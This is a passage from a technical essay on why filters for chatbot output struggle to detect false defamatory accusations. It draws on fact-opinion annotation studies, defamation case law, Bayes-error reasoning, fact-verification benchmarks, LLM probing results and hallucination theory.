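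The best English system scored a macro F1 of 0.81 on 300 test sentences, compared with 0.54 for a simple baseline. The best scores were 0.85 in German, 0.69 in Arabic and 0.51 in Greek, for which the organisers supplied no training data. Most teams trained fairly small language models, so a large guard model in late 2026 might score higher.

Human disagreement will probably last longer. Three annotators labelled each sentence in the English test, and their agreement was 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When people disagree this much about the right answer, a model may score higher partly because it has learned these annotators' habits.

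The labels also differ from the legal distinction. The competition used rules by Antici, Galassi and colleagues (2023), in *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles*. They wanted to separate sentences from which a computer could extract information directly from those that need more processing. That is a reasonable goal for a fact-checking system, but it gives some odd results for defamation:

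- A sentence with sarcasm or "downgrading expressions" is subjective. "That disgrace Dana Reed was convicted of embezzlement in 2021" would count as subjective because of one word, although it contains a provable accusation.
- A verbatim quotation is objective, because the words aren't the writer's. A volunteer's remark that Reed is "a disgrace" would therefore be objective, although nobody could prove it false.
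- A comment that leaves a question open without drawing a conclusion is objective. The D.C. Circuit treated questions as a sign of opinion.

A company that passed only "objective" sentences to its defamation filter would miss the insult that includes a claim about a conviction. It could instead look for factual claims within each sentence and ignore the tone. Automated fact-checking often starts this way. In another 2025 CheckThat! task, systems had to extract claims from posts and rewrite them in a standard form. Such a system would reduce the insult to "Dana Reed was convicted of embezzlement in 2021" and drop the word "disgrace".

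Claim extraction can miss defamatory claims. Fact-checkers have limited time, so their systems often select claims that are "check-worthy", meaning important enough to investigate. A detector trained to find claims of national interest might miss an accusation against the treasurer of a small charity, even though it could ruin that person's life. For defamation, the detector should rank claims by how much they could harm the person, regardless of how much they interest the public.

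Antici and colleagues also tested whether context helps. In a pilot with 70 sentences, some annotators read each sentence alone and others read it within its article. Agreement was 0.53 without context and 0.38 with it. Discussion afterwards showed that annotators tended to mark an ambiguous sentence as subjective if clearly subjective sentences surrounded it. The researchers therefore had annotators label the final collection without context, which was also quicker.

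Labeling sentences in isolation removes evidence that courts use in defamation cases. Readers interpret an ambiguous sentence differently when it appears in a heated opinion column, and the D.C. Circuit told judges to take that into account. The pilot was small, but it suggests that labeling sentences in context makes the labels less consistent, though also closer to the legal question. A guard model that reads whole conversations needs labels made in context, even if its annotators disagree more often.

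Subjectivity scores may be more useful for directing human attention than for filtering text automatically. The browser tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) highlights subjective sentences and lets the user adjust the threshold. Its classifier has an F1 score of 0.78 in English. A person reading a highlighted insult can notice that it also alleges a criminal conviction, but nobody makes that check when a filter blocks or passes text automatically.

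### How ordinary readers do

Courts appeal to an average or reasonable reader, and Pew Research Center has tested how well real readers tell factual statements from opinions. For *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), Pew gave 5,035 American adults five of each about politics and current events. The instructions explained that a factual statement was one that evidence could prove or disprove, whether or not it was accurate.

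Only 26% of people classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. Both figures are much better than chance, since someone guessing at random would get all five right about 3% of the time. But 28% got two or fewer of the factual statements right. Most people classified two borderline statements as opinions. One was "Voter fraud across the U.S. has undermined the results of our elections", which is partly factual but hard to settle because "undermined" is vague.

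Political loyalty affected the answers. About 89% of Democrats recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, compared with 63% of Republicans. People who wrongly called a factual statement an opinion usually disagreed with the statement. Many of them seem to have taken "factual" to mean "true", despite the instructions.

*Fact-opinion differentiation*, a 2024 paper, reports a 2019 YouGov survey that reused Pew's ten statements and added two. One was the false statement "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old". Evidence can disprove this, so it is a statement of fact, but only 26% of respondents classified it that way. The researchers suspect that many people thought something like "that's wrong, but they're entitled to their opinion". Across all twelve statements, 45.7% of respondents did no better than chance.

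This kind of mistake could be serious in a filter's training data. If annotators call an accusation an opinion because they know it is false, they remove the cases that a defamation filter should catch. The age of the Earth is an unusual example, because religious belief may affect the answers, and one survey question is weak evidence. Still, a developer could guard against this by asking annotators what evidence would settle a claim before asking what kind of statement it is.

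### Breaking the legal question into steps

Detailed instructions can help annotators who aren't lawyers. Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch (2019), in *From legal to technical concept*, studied which German political tweets could be crimes, and turned the offences of insult and defamation into a series of decisions for annotators. They contrast German law, in which judges apply abstract rules to cases, with the Anglo-American tradition of reasoning from earlier cases. Abstract rules are easier to convert into a questionnaire. An American version would have to summarise rulings such as Ollman and Milkovich, and annotators would have to decide which ruling a new sentence most resembles.

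Frederike Zufall and colleagues later took a similar approach to hate speech under European Union rules. They divided the legal question into simpler decisions and found that people without legal training could then label posts consistently. A model trained to predict directly whether a post was punishable performed worse than models trained separately to identify which group a post targets and how it targets that group. Separate decisions also make it easier to see why the system reached its verdict.

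The same design would suit the early stages of a defamation filter. One classifier could detect an identifiable person, another damage and a third a factual claim, and a developer could test each against its own labels. If a user complained that the filter had blocked a joke about Reed, the company could see that the third classifier had wrongly labelled the joke a factual claim. With a single score, the company could see only that the filter was wrong.

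Separate stages also create more chances to miss something. If each classifier recognises its feature in 90% of the cases where it is present, and their errors are independent, a system that requires all three would catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the accusations. A developer could lower the thresholds to catch more, but this would also produce more false alarms. Another option is to give one model all three questions along with the whole conversation.

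Newer language models can follow such a scheme from a prompt. The German experiments by Gnadt and colleagues support this, since GPT-5.5 did much better with a step-by-step legal test and labelled examples. But dividing the question into steps works better for hate speech than for defamation. Whether a post incites hatred against a group usually depends on its wording and setting, so annotators can answer each step by reading. In defamation, the steps lead to a factual accusation, and someone then has to find out whether it is true.

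### Using an accusation detector

Suppose a filter made all three judgements perfectly. It would flag every damaging factual claim about a real person, whether true or false.

If a chatbot made 1,000 accusations and 50 were false, a filter that detects accusations perfectly would flag all 1,000. If the company used it to block false accusations, it would block 950 accurate statements along with the 50 false ones, a precision of 5%. Better detection of accusations could not raise that precision, because the filter already makes no errors at that task.

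The flags still help decide which answers to check further. If the same chatbot produced 100,000 answers and made each accusation in a different one, the detector would send 1% of the answers to a slower check. It could also pass on the exact claim and the person's name, so the next stage would not have to search the whole answer. A company that cannot check claims could have the chatbot leave out unsupported accusations against private people, though users would then lose some accurate information about those people.

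## Why wording alone does not settle whether a claim is false

Once a filter has found an accusation, it still has to determine whether the accusation is false. Courts do this by comparing the statement with what happened, but a filter that reads only the text has nothing to compare it with.

### What counts as false

The leading case on the "gist or sting" rule in the New Jersey jury instructions, known as substantial truth, is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a magazine profile that attributed quotations to him that he denied saying. He argued that any deliberate change to a quotation, apart from correcting grammar, made it false. The Court disagreed and asked whether the change altered the meaning. A statement is false only if it "would have a different effect on the mind of the reader" from the truth.

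The profile quoted Masson as saying that senior colleagues considered him an "intellectual gigolo". On tape, he said they thought he was too junior for important analysts to be seen with him. The Court compared the two remarks and held that a jury could find a material difference between them.

The same comparison applies to the sentence about Dana Reed's conviction for embezzlement. A wrong year would hardly change what readers think of Reed, but the sentence is false if a jury acquitted Reed or the conviction was for careless driving. A filter can estimate how readers would react to the sentence, but it needs the facts of the case to estimate how they would react to the truth.

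### Who has to prove it

When nobody can establish what happened, the result depends on which side has to prove its case. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered newspaper articles that linked Maurice Hepps, whose company franchised a chain of drinks shops, to organised crime. Pennsylvania law presumed that damaging statements were false and required the publisher to prove them true. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this rule violated the First Amendment and that a private person who sues a media defendant over a matter of public concern must prove that the statement is false.

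The majority accepted that either rule would produce some wrong results. Some plaintiffs will lose their cases over false statements if they have to prove falsity, and some publishers will pay damages for true statements if they have to prove truth. The Court called the speech in these cases "unknowably true or false" and chose to protect it, because people might otherwise keep quiet about things they believed but couldn't prove.

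English law puts the burden of proving truth on the defendant. According to the explanatory notes to the *Defamation Act 2013*, the defence of truth succeeds if the defendant shows that the "sting" of the statement is substantially true. Proving that someone else made the accusation first is not enough.

Suppose the chatbot writes that Reed "took money from the food bank", and the charity has lost its accounts. Without that evidence, Reed would lose an American case like Hepps's, but in England the truth defence would fail. The text and the evidence are the same, so a filter meant to predict the legal result would need to know which country's rule applied. A developer who labels training examples "true" or "false" also has to decide what to do with accusations that nobody can prove or disprove.

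### When a court record changes

Checking an accusation can give different answers at different times, even for a criminal conviction, which seems to be the easiest kind to check. Under a 1968 English provision, *Conclusiveness of convictions for purposes of defamation actions*, proof that a plaintiff "stands convicted" of an offence is conclusive evidence that the plaintiff committed it. The rule applies only if the conviction still stands when the court decides the issue. If an appeal court has quashed it by then, the defendant has to prove the crime in some other way.

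The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* changed the answer for many people at once. The Post Office had prosecuted people who ran its branches, using figures from an accounting program called Horizon. The Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little to salvage* recounts that officials denied the program was faulty until the High Court found otherwise in 2019. The Act quashed every conviction it covered on 24 May 2024, and it treats each one as if a court had quashed it on appeal. The day before, English courts would have treated "She stole from the Post Office" as conclusively proved if it was said of someone with such a conviction, but once the conviction was quashed, the same statement was a damaging accusation without that proof.

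American courts have treated old news reports differently. Justia's *Martin v. Hearst Corp* (2015) describes how a woman sued over several media outlets' reports of her arrest on drug charges. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and Connecticut erased the records. She argued that this made the articles false. The appeals court ruled that erasing a record doesn't "convert once true facts into falsehoods", as quoted in *Reports on Expunged Arrest Can't Be Erased From the Internet*.

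The Martin ruling concerned articles that were accurate when published, but a chatbot writes a new statement each time someone asks. If a court quashed Reed's conviction last month, "was convicted in 2021" still describes a past event accurately, but readers will probably assume that the conviction stands. "Reed has a conviction for embezzlement" would be false. A filter that approved either sentence last year would approve it again now, because the wording hasn't changed.

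### The argument in symbols

In the Reed example, everything a filter receives is the same whether the conviction is real or invented. Any filter whose verdict is determined by that input will therefore give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

Randomizing the filter's decision doesn't help. If the filter blocks x with probability r, its chance of error is r in the world where the sentence is true and 1 − r in the world where it is false. The two add up to 1 whatever r is.

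This argument is about a single text. Over many texts a filter can do better than chance, because some kinds of accusation are false more often than others. Let z be the information the filter uses, and let η(z) = P(false | z) be the share of statements with that information that are false. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to block when η(z) is above one half and pass otherwise. The filter is then wrong with probability η(z) or 1 − η(z), whichever is smaller, and averaging over all statements gives

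lowest achievable error = E[min(η(z), 1 − η(z))].

This quantity is called the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes it as a limit that the data sets on every machine-learning model. A larger model may get closer to the limit but can't go below it using the same z. Anything the model learned about Reed in training would be part of z, so the limit for wording alone applies only to a filter that knows nothing about Reed.

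An invented example shows how searching court records can reduce a filter's errors. Suppose a filter sorts accusations by wording into two equally large groups, one in which 10% are false and one in which 40% are. Most accusations in both groups are true, so the filter makes the fewest errors by passing everything, and it is wrong 25% of the time. Now suppose it can also search court records, and the search finds a matching record for half of the accusations in the second group. Of those with a record, 2% are false, and of those without one, 78% are. If the filter blocks the accusations in the second group that have no record, its error rate in that group falls from 40% to 12%, and its overall error rate falls from 25% to 11%.

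Extra information may also be useless. Knowing the day of the week on which the chatbot wrote the sentence, for example, would leave the limit at 25%. But extra information can't raise the limit, because an ideal filter could ignore it. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves this for any way of counting losses, so it also holds if passing a false accusation is much worse than blocking a true one. The proof assumes the best possible use of the information, so a real model may still do worse with a misleading document than with none.

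Good calibration doesn't remove this limit either. A filter is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the statements it scores at 30% are false. As Ushio and colleagues point out, a model that gives every case the same score, equal to the overall share of positive cases, is perfectly calibrated. Such a filter couldn't distinguish one accusation from another.

### Guessing from the claim alone

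Researchers have measured how well a classifier can judge claims from their wording alone, mostly with a fact-checking dataset called FEVER. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020), fifty annotators wrote its 185,445 short claims from Wikipedia sentences, including paraphrases and negations of earlier claims. They then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to decide from it. A system is supposed to find the relevant sentences and compare them with the claim.

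In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT, a standard language model at the time, to predict each claim's label from its wording alone, without any evidence. This claim-only classifier was right 61.7% of the time, while always choosing one label would have scored 33.3%. One of the best systems that used evidence scored only about eight points higher.

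Negation was much of the explanation. About 20% of all claims in the training data had the label "refuted", but the share was 83% for claims containing "did not", 88% for "failed to" and 87% for "refused to". Annotators had often written false claims by negating true ones, so the model learned to associate negation with the "refuted" label.

BERT might also have drawn on facts from Wikipedia, which was part of its training data. To check, the researchers trained a simpler classifier twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations that carry some general knowledge and 54.1% with random ones. This kind of general knowledge added about three points, so most of the advantage over 33.3% came from patterns in the claims.

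The researchers then built a test in which those patterns would not help. They took a claim and its evidence, such as "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a sentence from Roth's biography. They then wrote an opposite claim, that Roth is American, and an invented biography to support it. Pairing each claim with each biography gives four examples, in which each claim is true once and false once. A classifier that reads only the claim must score exactly 50% on such a set, for the same reason that a filter can't distinguish the two Reed worlds.

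Systems that received the evidence could have scored 100% on the new claims, but BERT fell from 86.2% on the ordinary true-or-false claims to 58.3% on the new ones, and the leading FEVER system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. They had apparently been relying on the claim even when they had the evidence. The researchers tried to correct this by giving more weight in training to claims that broke the pattern, such as true ones containing "did not". BERT then scored 61.6% on the new claims and 1.6 points lower than before on the ordinary ones.

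Later work made modest progress. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) compares several training methods on the same test, and the best reached about 66%. Researchers also built better data. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues describe VitaminC, a dataset based on real Wikipedia edits. For each edit, annotators used the old and new versions of the page to write one claim that it supported and one that it refuted. Models trained on this dataset were about 10% more accurate on adversarial fact-checking tests. The dataset resembles the quashed conviction case in that the correct answer changes when the record does. Schuster and colleagues give a similar example from tennis, where the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until Simona Halep won in July 2019.

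A model can find clues to the verdict in the wording of ordinary claims as well as FEVER's artificial ones. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on several collections of claims. On FEVER, with the undecidable claims removed, RoBERTa scored 79.1% from the claims alone and 92.2% with evidence. On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, two collections of claims that people had really made, the claim-only version did better than one that also read a second sentence. That second sentence wasn't proper evidence, so the result doesn't show that evidence is unhelpful.

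These clues help little with the Reed sentence. It contains no negation or unusual phrase, and thousands of accurate news reports use the same wording about other people. A modern model might contain information about a particular person, but using that information is different from detecting a falsehood by its style.

### Writing style and machine-written falsehoods

People sometimes write differently when they lie, and researchers have had some success detecting human deception from style. But an output classifier reads text from a language model, and the model may use the same style whether or not the content is true. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* with Grover, a model that writes news text and detects machine-written news.

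In one experiment, researchers gave Grover news articles and had it answer questions about them. Annotators discarded the nonsensical answers and marked the rest as true or false. The researchers then trained Grover's detector to tell the true answers from the false ones. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Part of its success came from length, because longer answers have more room for a mistake. A classifier that used only length reached 56%. The detector's accuracy was 62% on false answers of ten words or fewer, and the Reed accusation is not much longer than that.

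In a second experiment, they added one "not" or "no" to a *New York Times* article and deleted another, so that the number of negations stayed the same. The detector could hardly tell the altered articles from the originals. Its accuracy was 53% after one such change and only 65% after ten.

The same detector was much better at recognising whether a machine had written a text. It identified articles with a machine-written ending about 95% of the time, even when the ending was a single sentence. This is useful to a newspaper checking whether a person wrote a submission, but it doesn't help a chatbot's filter separate true answers from false ones, because a machine wrote them all.

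Two volunteers also tried the question-answering task. The one who saw only the text had an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71, and the one who could look things up scored 0.84. Two people are too few to say much about human ability, but the gap fits the formula, since the second volunteer had a larger z. The experiments also used language models that are now very old. Today's chatbots may leave different traces when they make something up, and a detector trained on a particular chatbot might find them. It still couldn't tell identical sentences apart.

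### When few accusations are false

Precision falls when violations are rare, as in the HaloGuard calculation, and false accusations may be rare too. The figures in this table are illustrative and assume that a chatbot makes 10,000 damaging factual claims about real people, of which 300 (3%) are false and 9,700 are true.

| False statements caught | False positive rate | False statements blocked | True statements blocked | Precision |
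|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 180 | 3,880 | 4.4% |
| 85% | 15% | 255 | 1,455 | 14.9% |
| 90% | 5% | 270 | 485 | 35.8% |

Grover's detector would fall between the first two rows if its error rates carried over to this setting. Even in the last row, nearly two out of three blocked statements are true. To catch 90% of the false statements with 90% precision, a filter could block no more than 30 of the 9,700 true ones, a false positive rate of about 0.3%.

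The filters look even worse if all mistakes count equally. With no filter, there are 300 errors, which are the false statements the chatbot delivers. The three filters make 4,000, 1,500 and 515 errors, counting both the false statements they miss and the true ones they block. A company would therefore use a filter only if it thought that passing a false accusation was worse than blocking a true one. Passing a false one would have to be about 22 times worse to justify using the weakest filter, and 5.7 and 1.8 times worse to justify the other two.

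The results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of accusations that are false. If 30% of the accusations were false, the middle filter's precision would be 71%. A tool that quotes court documents probably has a much lower base rate than a chatbot answering questions about obscure people from memory. To work out a filter's precision, a developer therefore needs both the filter's error rates and a fact-checked sample of the accusations its own product makes.

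### What blocking true accusations costs

People who most need to make an accusation often have little public proof of it. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help writing to a landlord about a caretaker who entered the flat at night and took money. The letter accuses an identifiable person of a crime that no news report or court record mentions. Its wording looks much like that of an accusation the chatbot invented. If a filter blocks the draft, the tenant loses help with a complaint that may be true.

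Journalists have a similar problem with confidential sources. At the Hepps trial, the newspaper's staff relied several times on a state law that let them refuse to name their sources. A reporter who uses a chatbot to edit a draft may have good evidence that never reaches the filter.

A whistleblower's accusation may contradict the official record. Before 2019, a branch manager who accused the Post Office of prosecuting people with faulty figures was contradicting its denials and a long list of criminal convictions. A filter trained to treat official statements as true would have flagged the manager's account and passed the Post Office's.

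The mistakes may also affect some accusations more than others. "Failed to", "refused to" and "did not" were among the strongest signs of a false claim in FEVER, but they are also the normal way to describe neglect, as in "The trustees failed to report the missing money." A filter that had learned the same association would be especially likely to block complaints about people who ignored a problem. Nobody seems to have tested a defamation filter for this, but a developer could do so by comparing its scores for matched accusations with and without these phrases.

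In Hepps, the Supreme Court worried that fear of liability would stop people from saying true things, so it accepted that some false statements would go unpunished. The First Amendment restricts governments, so it doesn't stop a company from filtering its own chatbot. A blocked answer is also less serious than a court judgment, because the user can still write the letter without help. But a chatbot user, unlike a defendant in court, usually gets no chance to produce evidence.

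Some operators may reasonably accept these drawbacks. A bank's customer-service chatbot has little reason to discuss anyone's criminal record, so blocking true accusations would barely affect its users, while a single false one could lead to a lawsuit. The operator of a children's homework helper could make the same choice about private individuals, but would need to allow accusations in history lessons. Operators of products like these can block every accusation the filter detects, true or false, so they don't need it to guess falsity from wording.

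The choice is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because mistakes affect the company and the public differently. If the chatbot defames Reed, the company may have to pay damages. If it withholds a true report that Reed stole from a previous charity, the company at most annoys a user, while the food bank and its donors suffer the loss. A company that sets the threshold by its own legal risk will therefore tend to block more true accusations than the public would want.

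## What a classifier can check from its own stored knowledge

Developers train language models on court reports, biographies and years of news, so a classifier built on one can probably recall that a famous politician went to prison. It is much less likely to recall anything about the treasurer of a small food bank.

### Three ways to get a verdict

The simplest way to use a model's stored knowledge is to ask it whether a claim is true. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and ten worked examples, and told them to write a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE". One instruction was to label a claim false for even a small error in a date or number. That doesn't suit defamation, but a developer could rewrite the instruction to follow the rule of substantial truth, under which minor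 errors don't make a statement false.

A second way is to measure how probable the model finds the text. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity averages these over a claim of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)).

A claim that Zürich is in Portugal has high perplexity because "Portugal" is an unlikely word there. But a rare surname or an odd turn of phrase also raises perplexity, even when the claim is true. Some newer measures are designed to count only uncertainty about the content, not the phrasing.

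The third way is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. The simplest kind is

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is a list of activations, w and b are weights learned from claims labelled true or false, and σ converts the result to a probability. Probes cost little because the model computes h anyway. They may also find information that the model doesn't express. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model can encode the right answer internally and still write a wrong one.

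### Nine sets of claims

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on 52,668 claims from nine test sets. They used three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini), with GPT-4.1 as a much larger reference model. Each claim had to name its subject and make sense on its own, and the methods had no access to the surrounding conversation or any documents.

The researchers also built their own probe, INTRA. For each of the model's middle layers, it takes a weighted average of the activations across the claim's tokens, and a linear classifier turns that average into a probability that the claim is true. INTRA then puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale and adds them up with learned weights. With Llama, INTRA averaged 77.7 using the middle layers (11 to 22), but only 65.3 using the first few and 68.0 using the last few.

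These scores are ROC-AUC multiplied by 100. A score of 84 means that the method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one 84% of the time. Guessing would score 50. The score is not the share of claims the method judges correctly, which depends on the threshold for calling a claim false.

| Test set | Claims | Llama 3.1 8B, asked | Llama 3.1 8B, INTRA | Llama 3.1 8B, asked with search results | GPT-4.1, no search |
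|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Template sentences placing a city in a country | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Companies | Template sentences about companies | 89.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 92.3 |
| CounterFact | Template sentences on citizenship, ownership and so on | 75.4 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 90.8 |
| UHead | Claims from a chatbot's long answers on popular subjects | 72.8 | 66.4 | 72.7 | 87.0 |
| PopQA | A chatbot's short answers on subjects from famous to obscure | 72.8 | 89.3 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
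| Wild Hallucinations | Claims from a chatbot's long answers on subjects missing from Wikipedia | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
| Common Claims | Statements generated by GPT-3 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 80.3 |
| AVeriTeC | Real-world claims that people checked | 62.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| X-Fact | Statements in 25 languages, labelled by expert fact-checkers | 51.9 | 57.1 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| Average | | 74.7 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.0 |

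GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 from memory, and a far smaller model averaged 77.7 with search results, so these scores can't show whether memory works better than search. A fair comparison tests the same model with and without search. Search results raised the average by 3.0 points for Llama, 6.0 for Ministral and 7.4 for Phi-4-mini. The researchers didn't report a result for GPT-4.1 with search.

Llama's gain from searching came entirely from AVeriTeC and X-Fact, the two sets of claims that people had actually made. On the other seven sets, search had no effect or made the results slightly worse. GPT-4.1 also had its two lowest scores on AVeriTeC and X-Fact. Accusations are more like the claims in those two sets than like the template sentences in Cities, so a developer who tested a defamation filter on Cities would get a very misleading impression of the filter.

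The X-Fact scores should be read with some caution. When asked for a verdict, small models refused or did something similar on up to 58% of non-English claims, so their low scores partly reflect refusals. The search may also have found the fact-checkers' published verdicts.

INTRA's success depended on its training data and on the model it was used with. It was trained only on PopQA claims, and it beat the much larger GPT-4.1 on the PopQA test set but scored ten points below it on AVeriTeC. With Phi-4-mini, two simpler probes scored about 73 on average and INTRA scored 69.5.

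A classifier with a high ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms. On Wild Hallucinations, GPT-4.1 had a ROC-AUC of 81.8, but its PR-AUC, which roughly averages precision over all thresholds, was 49.1. False claims are probably a small minority in that set, as they may be among a chatbot's accusations.

All these methods are fast enough for a live filter that checks only the accusations in an answer. On one data-centre processor, INTRA took 56 milliseconds per claim with Ministral. Asking for a verdict took 250 milliseconds, or 950 with search results.

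### What newer models can recall

GPT-4.1 is an old model by late 2026, and models' stored knowledge has improved a lot since its release. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 67, even though the testers have removed questions that had become too easy.

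Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly. It gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, then, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time (12 out of 21). Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. A version of Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8% even though it is too small to store many facts, so a low rate evidently doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly.

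This test measures how well models answer questions, not how well they check claims, and none of its subject areas covers the private lives of ordinary people. A filter built on Claude Fable 5.2 would probably beat GPT-4.1 on most of the nine test sets above. Its advantage would be much smaller on a claim about Dana Reed if neither model's training data mentioned her.

### Generating errors and recognising them

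In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason why models invent facts about obscure people. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Their argument connects generating statements with classifying them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Someone builds a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are false ones drawn at random from E. The language model, which gives each statement x a probability m(x), can serve as a classifier by accepting x if m(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. If e is the share of the test that it misjudges, then the probability that the model generates a false statement satisfies

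generation error ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake. A false statement that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The classifier can also reject valid statements. A calibrated model gives rejected statements about the same total probability as the training distribution does. Each valid one can account for at most 1/|E| of that total, so most of the rest goes to false statements.

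One example is the birthday of someone who never appears in the training data. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It gets only the valid half of the test wrong, so e is 0.5. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong.

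The inequality implies that a calibrated model that rarely generates errors must be good at recognising them. It doesn't rule out a model that often generates errors but still recognises many of them, so a chatbot that invents an accusation could be of some use in checking it afterwards.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues then ask how often a model should err on arbitrary facts, which are facts that follow no pattern, so that nothing else in the data helps to predict them. They use the singleton rate:

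sr = (number of questions that the training data answers exactly once) / N,

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose the data has ten statements about birthdays, of which five are about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two local residents. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

The rate matters because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample that appears only once is a good guide to how likely the next item is to be something entirely new. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, about 20% of future questions will probably be about people whose birthdays never appeared at all, and the model can only guess at those. With a probability of at least 99%,

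generation error ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With only one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%.

A private person's criminal record is close to an arbitrary fact. No one could infer from Dana Reed's name or job whether a court convicted her, and a real conviction might appear in only one local news story. We should therefore expect a chatbot that answers questions about thousands of such people to invent some details unless it learns to decline.

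The formula doesn't apply directly to a filter deciding whether Reed has a conviction. That question has only one wrong answer, so |E| is 1, the second term is 2, and the bound is below zero. The filter also has a clue it wouldn't have for a birthday, since most charity treasurers have no conviction. The formula is more informative for open questions like "What is Dana Reed known for?", which can have hundreds of wrong answers.

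The result applies to models straight after their first stage of training, when they are usually well calibrated, so it doesn't make invented accusations inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". Such a system would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated in their sense.

### When the model remembers nothing

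If a classifier has no information about an accusation against a famous person, it can reasonably treat that absence as evidence that the accusation is false, because a model would almost certainly have learned about, say, a senator's conviction for fraud. This inference is much less reasonable for someone less well known, such as Reed.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 accusations against senators, half of them true, and the filter's model can recall 98% of the true ones. It recalls 49 and can't recall the other 51, of which 50 are false, so an accusation it can't recall is false 98% of the time. Now suppose the accusations are against private people and the model can recall only 30% of the true ones. It can't recall 85 accusations, of which 50 are false and 35 are true. If the filter blocked all 85, about two in five of the blocked accusations would be true.

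The experiments include some evidence on obscure subjects, because Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the PopQA claims into five groups by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. INTRA did best in all five groups, while the methods based on the probability of the text failed on the least-viewed subjects. But even those subjects are famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, and Reed isn't.

Wild Hallucinations is closer because its subjects are missing from Wikipedia, and GPT-4.1 scores a fairly good 81.8 on it. But the false claims came from a small model, and some may have been easy for a larger one to spot. The researchers also needed documents to label the claims, so the set can't include people nobody has published anything about.

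Events after training cause the opposite problem. Suppose a filter's training data ends in June and a court convicts a well-known senator of fraud in October. The filter has no record of the conviction, and when the accused is a senator, a missing record normally means the accusation is false. The filter may therefore block an accurate report with great confidence, just when most people are asking about it. A developer can give the filter its cutoff date and have it treat later events as undecided. This works if the claim includes a date, but not for a claim like "The senator has a conviction for fraud," which doesn't indicate when the conviction happened.

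### Errors that the filter and the chatbot share

A company may use one model to write answers and another to check them, hoping that they won't make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models do make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, from 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance. In another set, from 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

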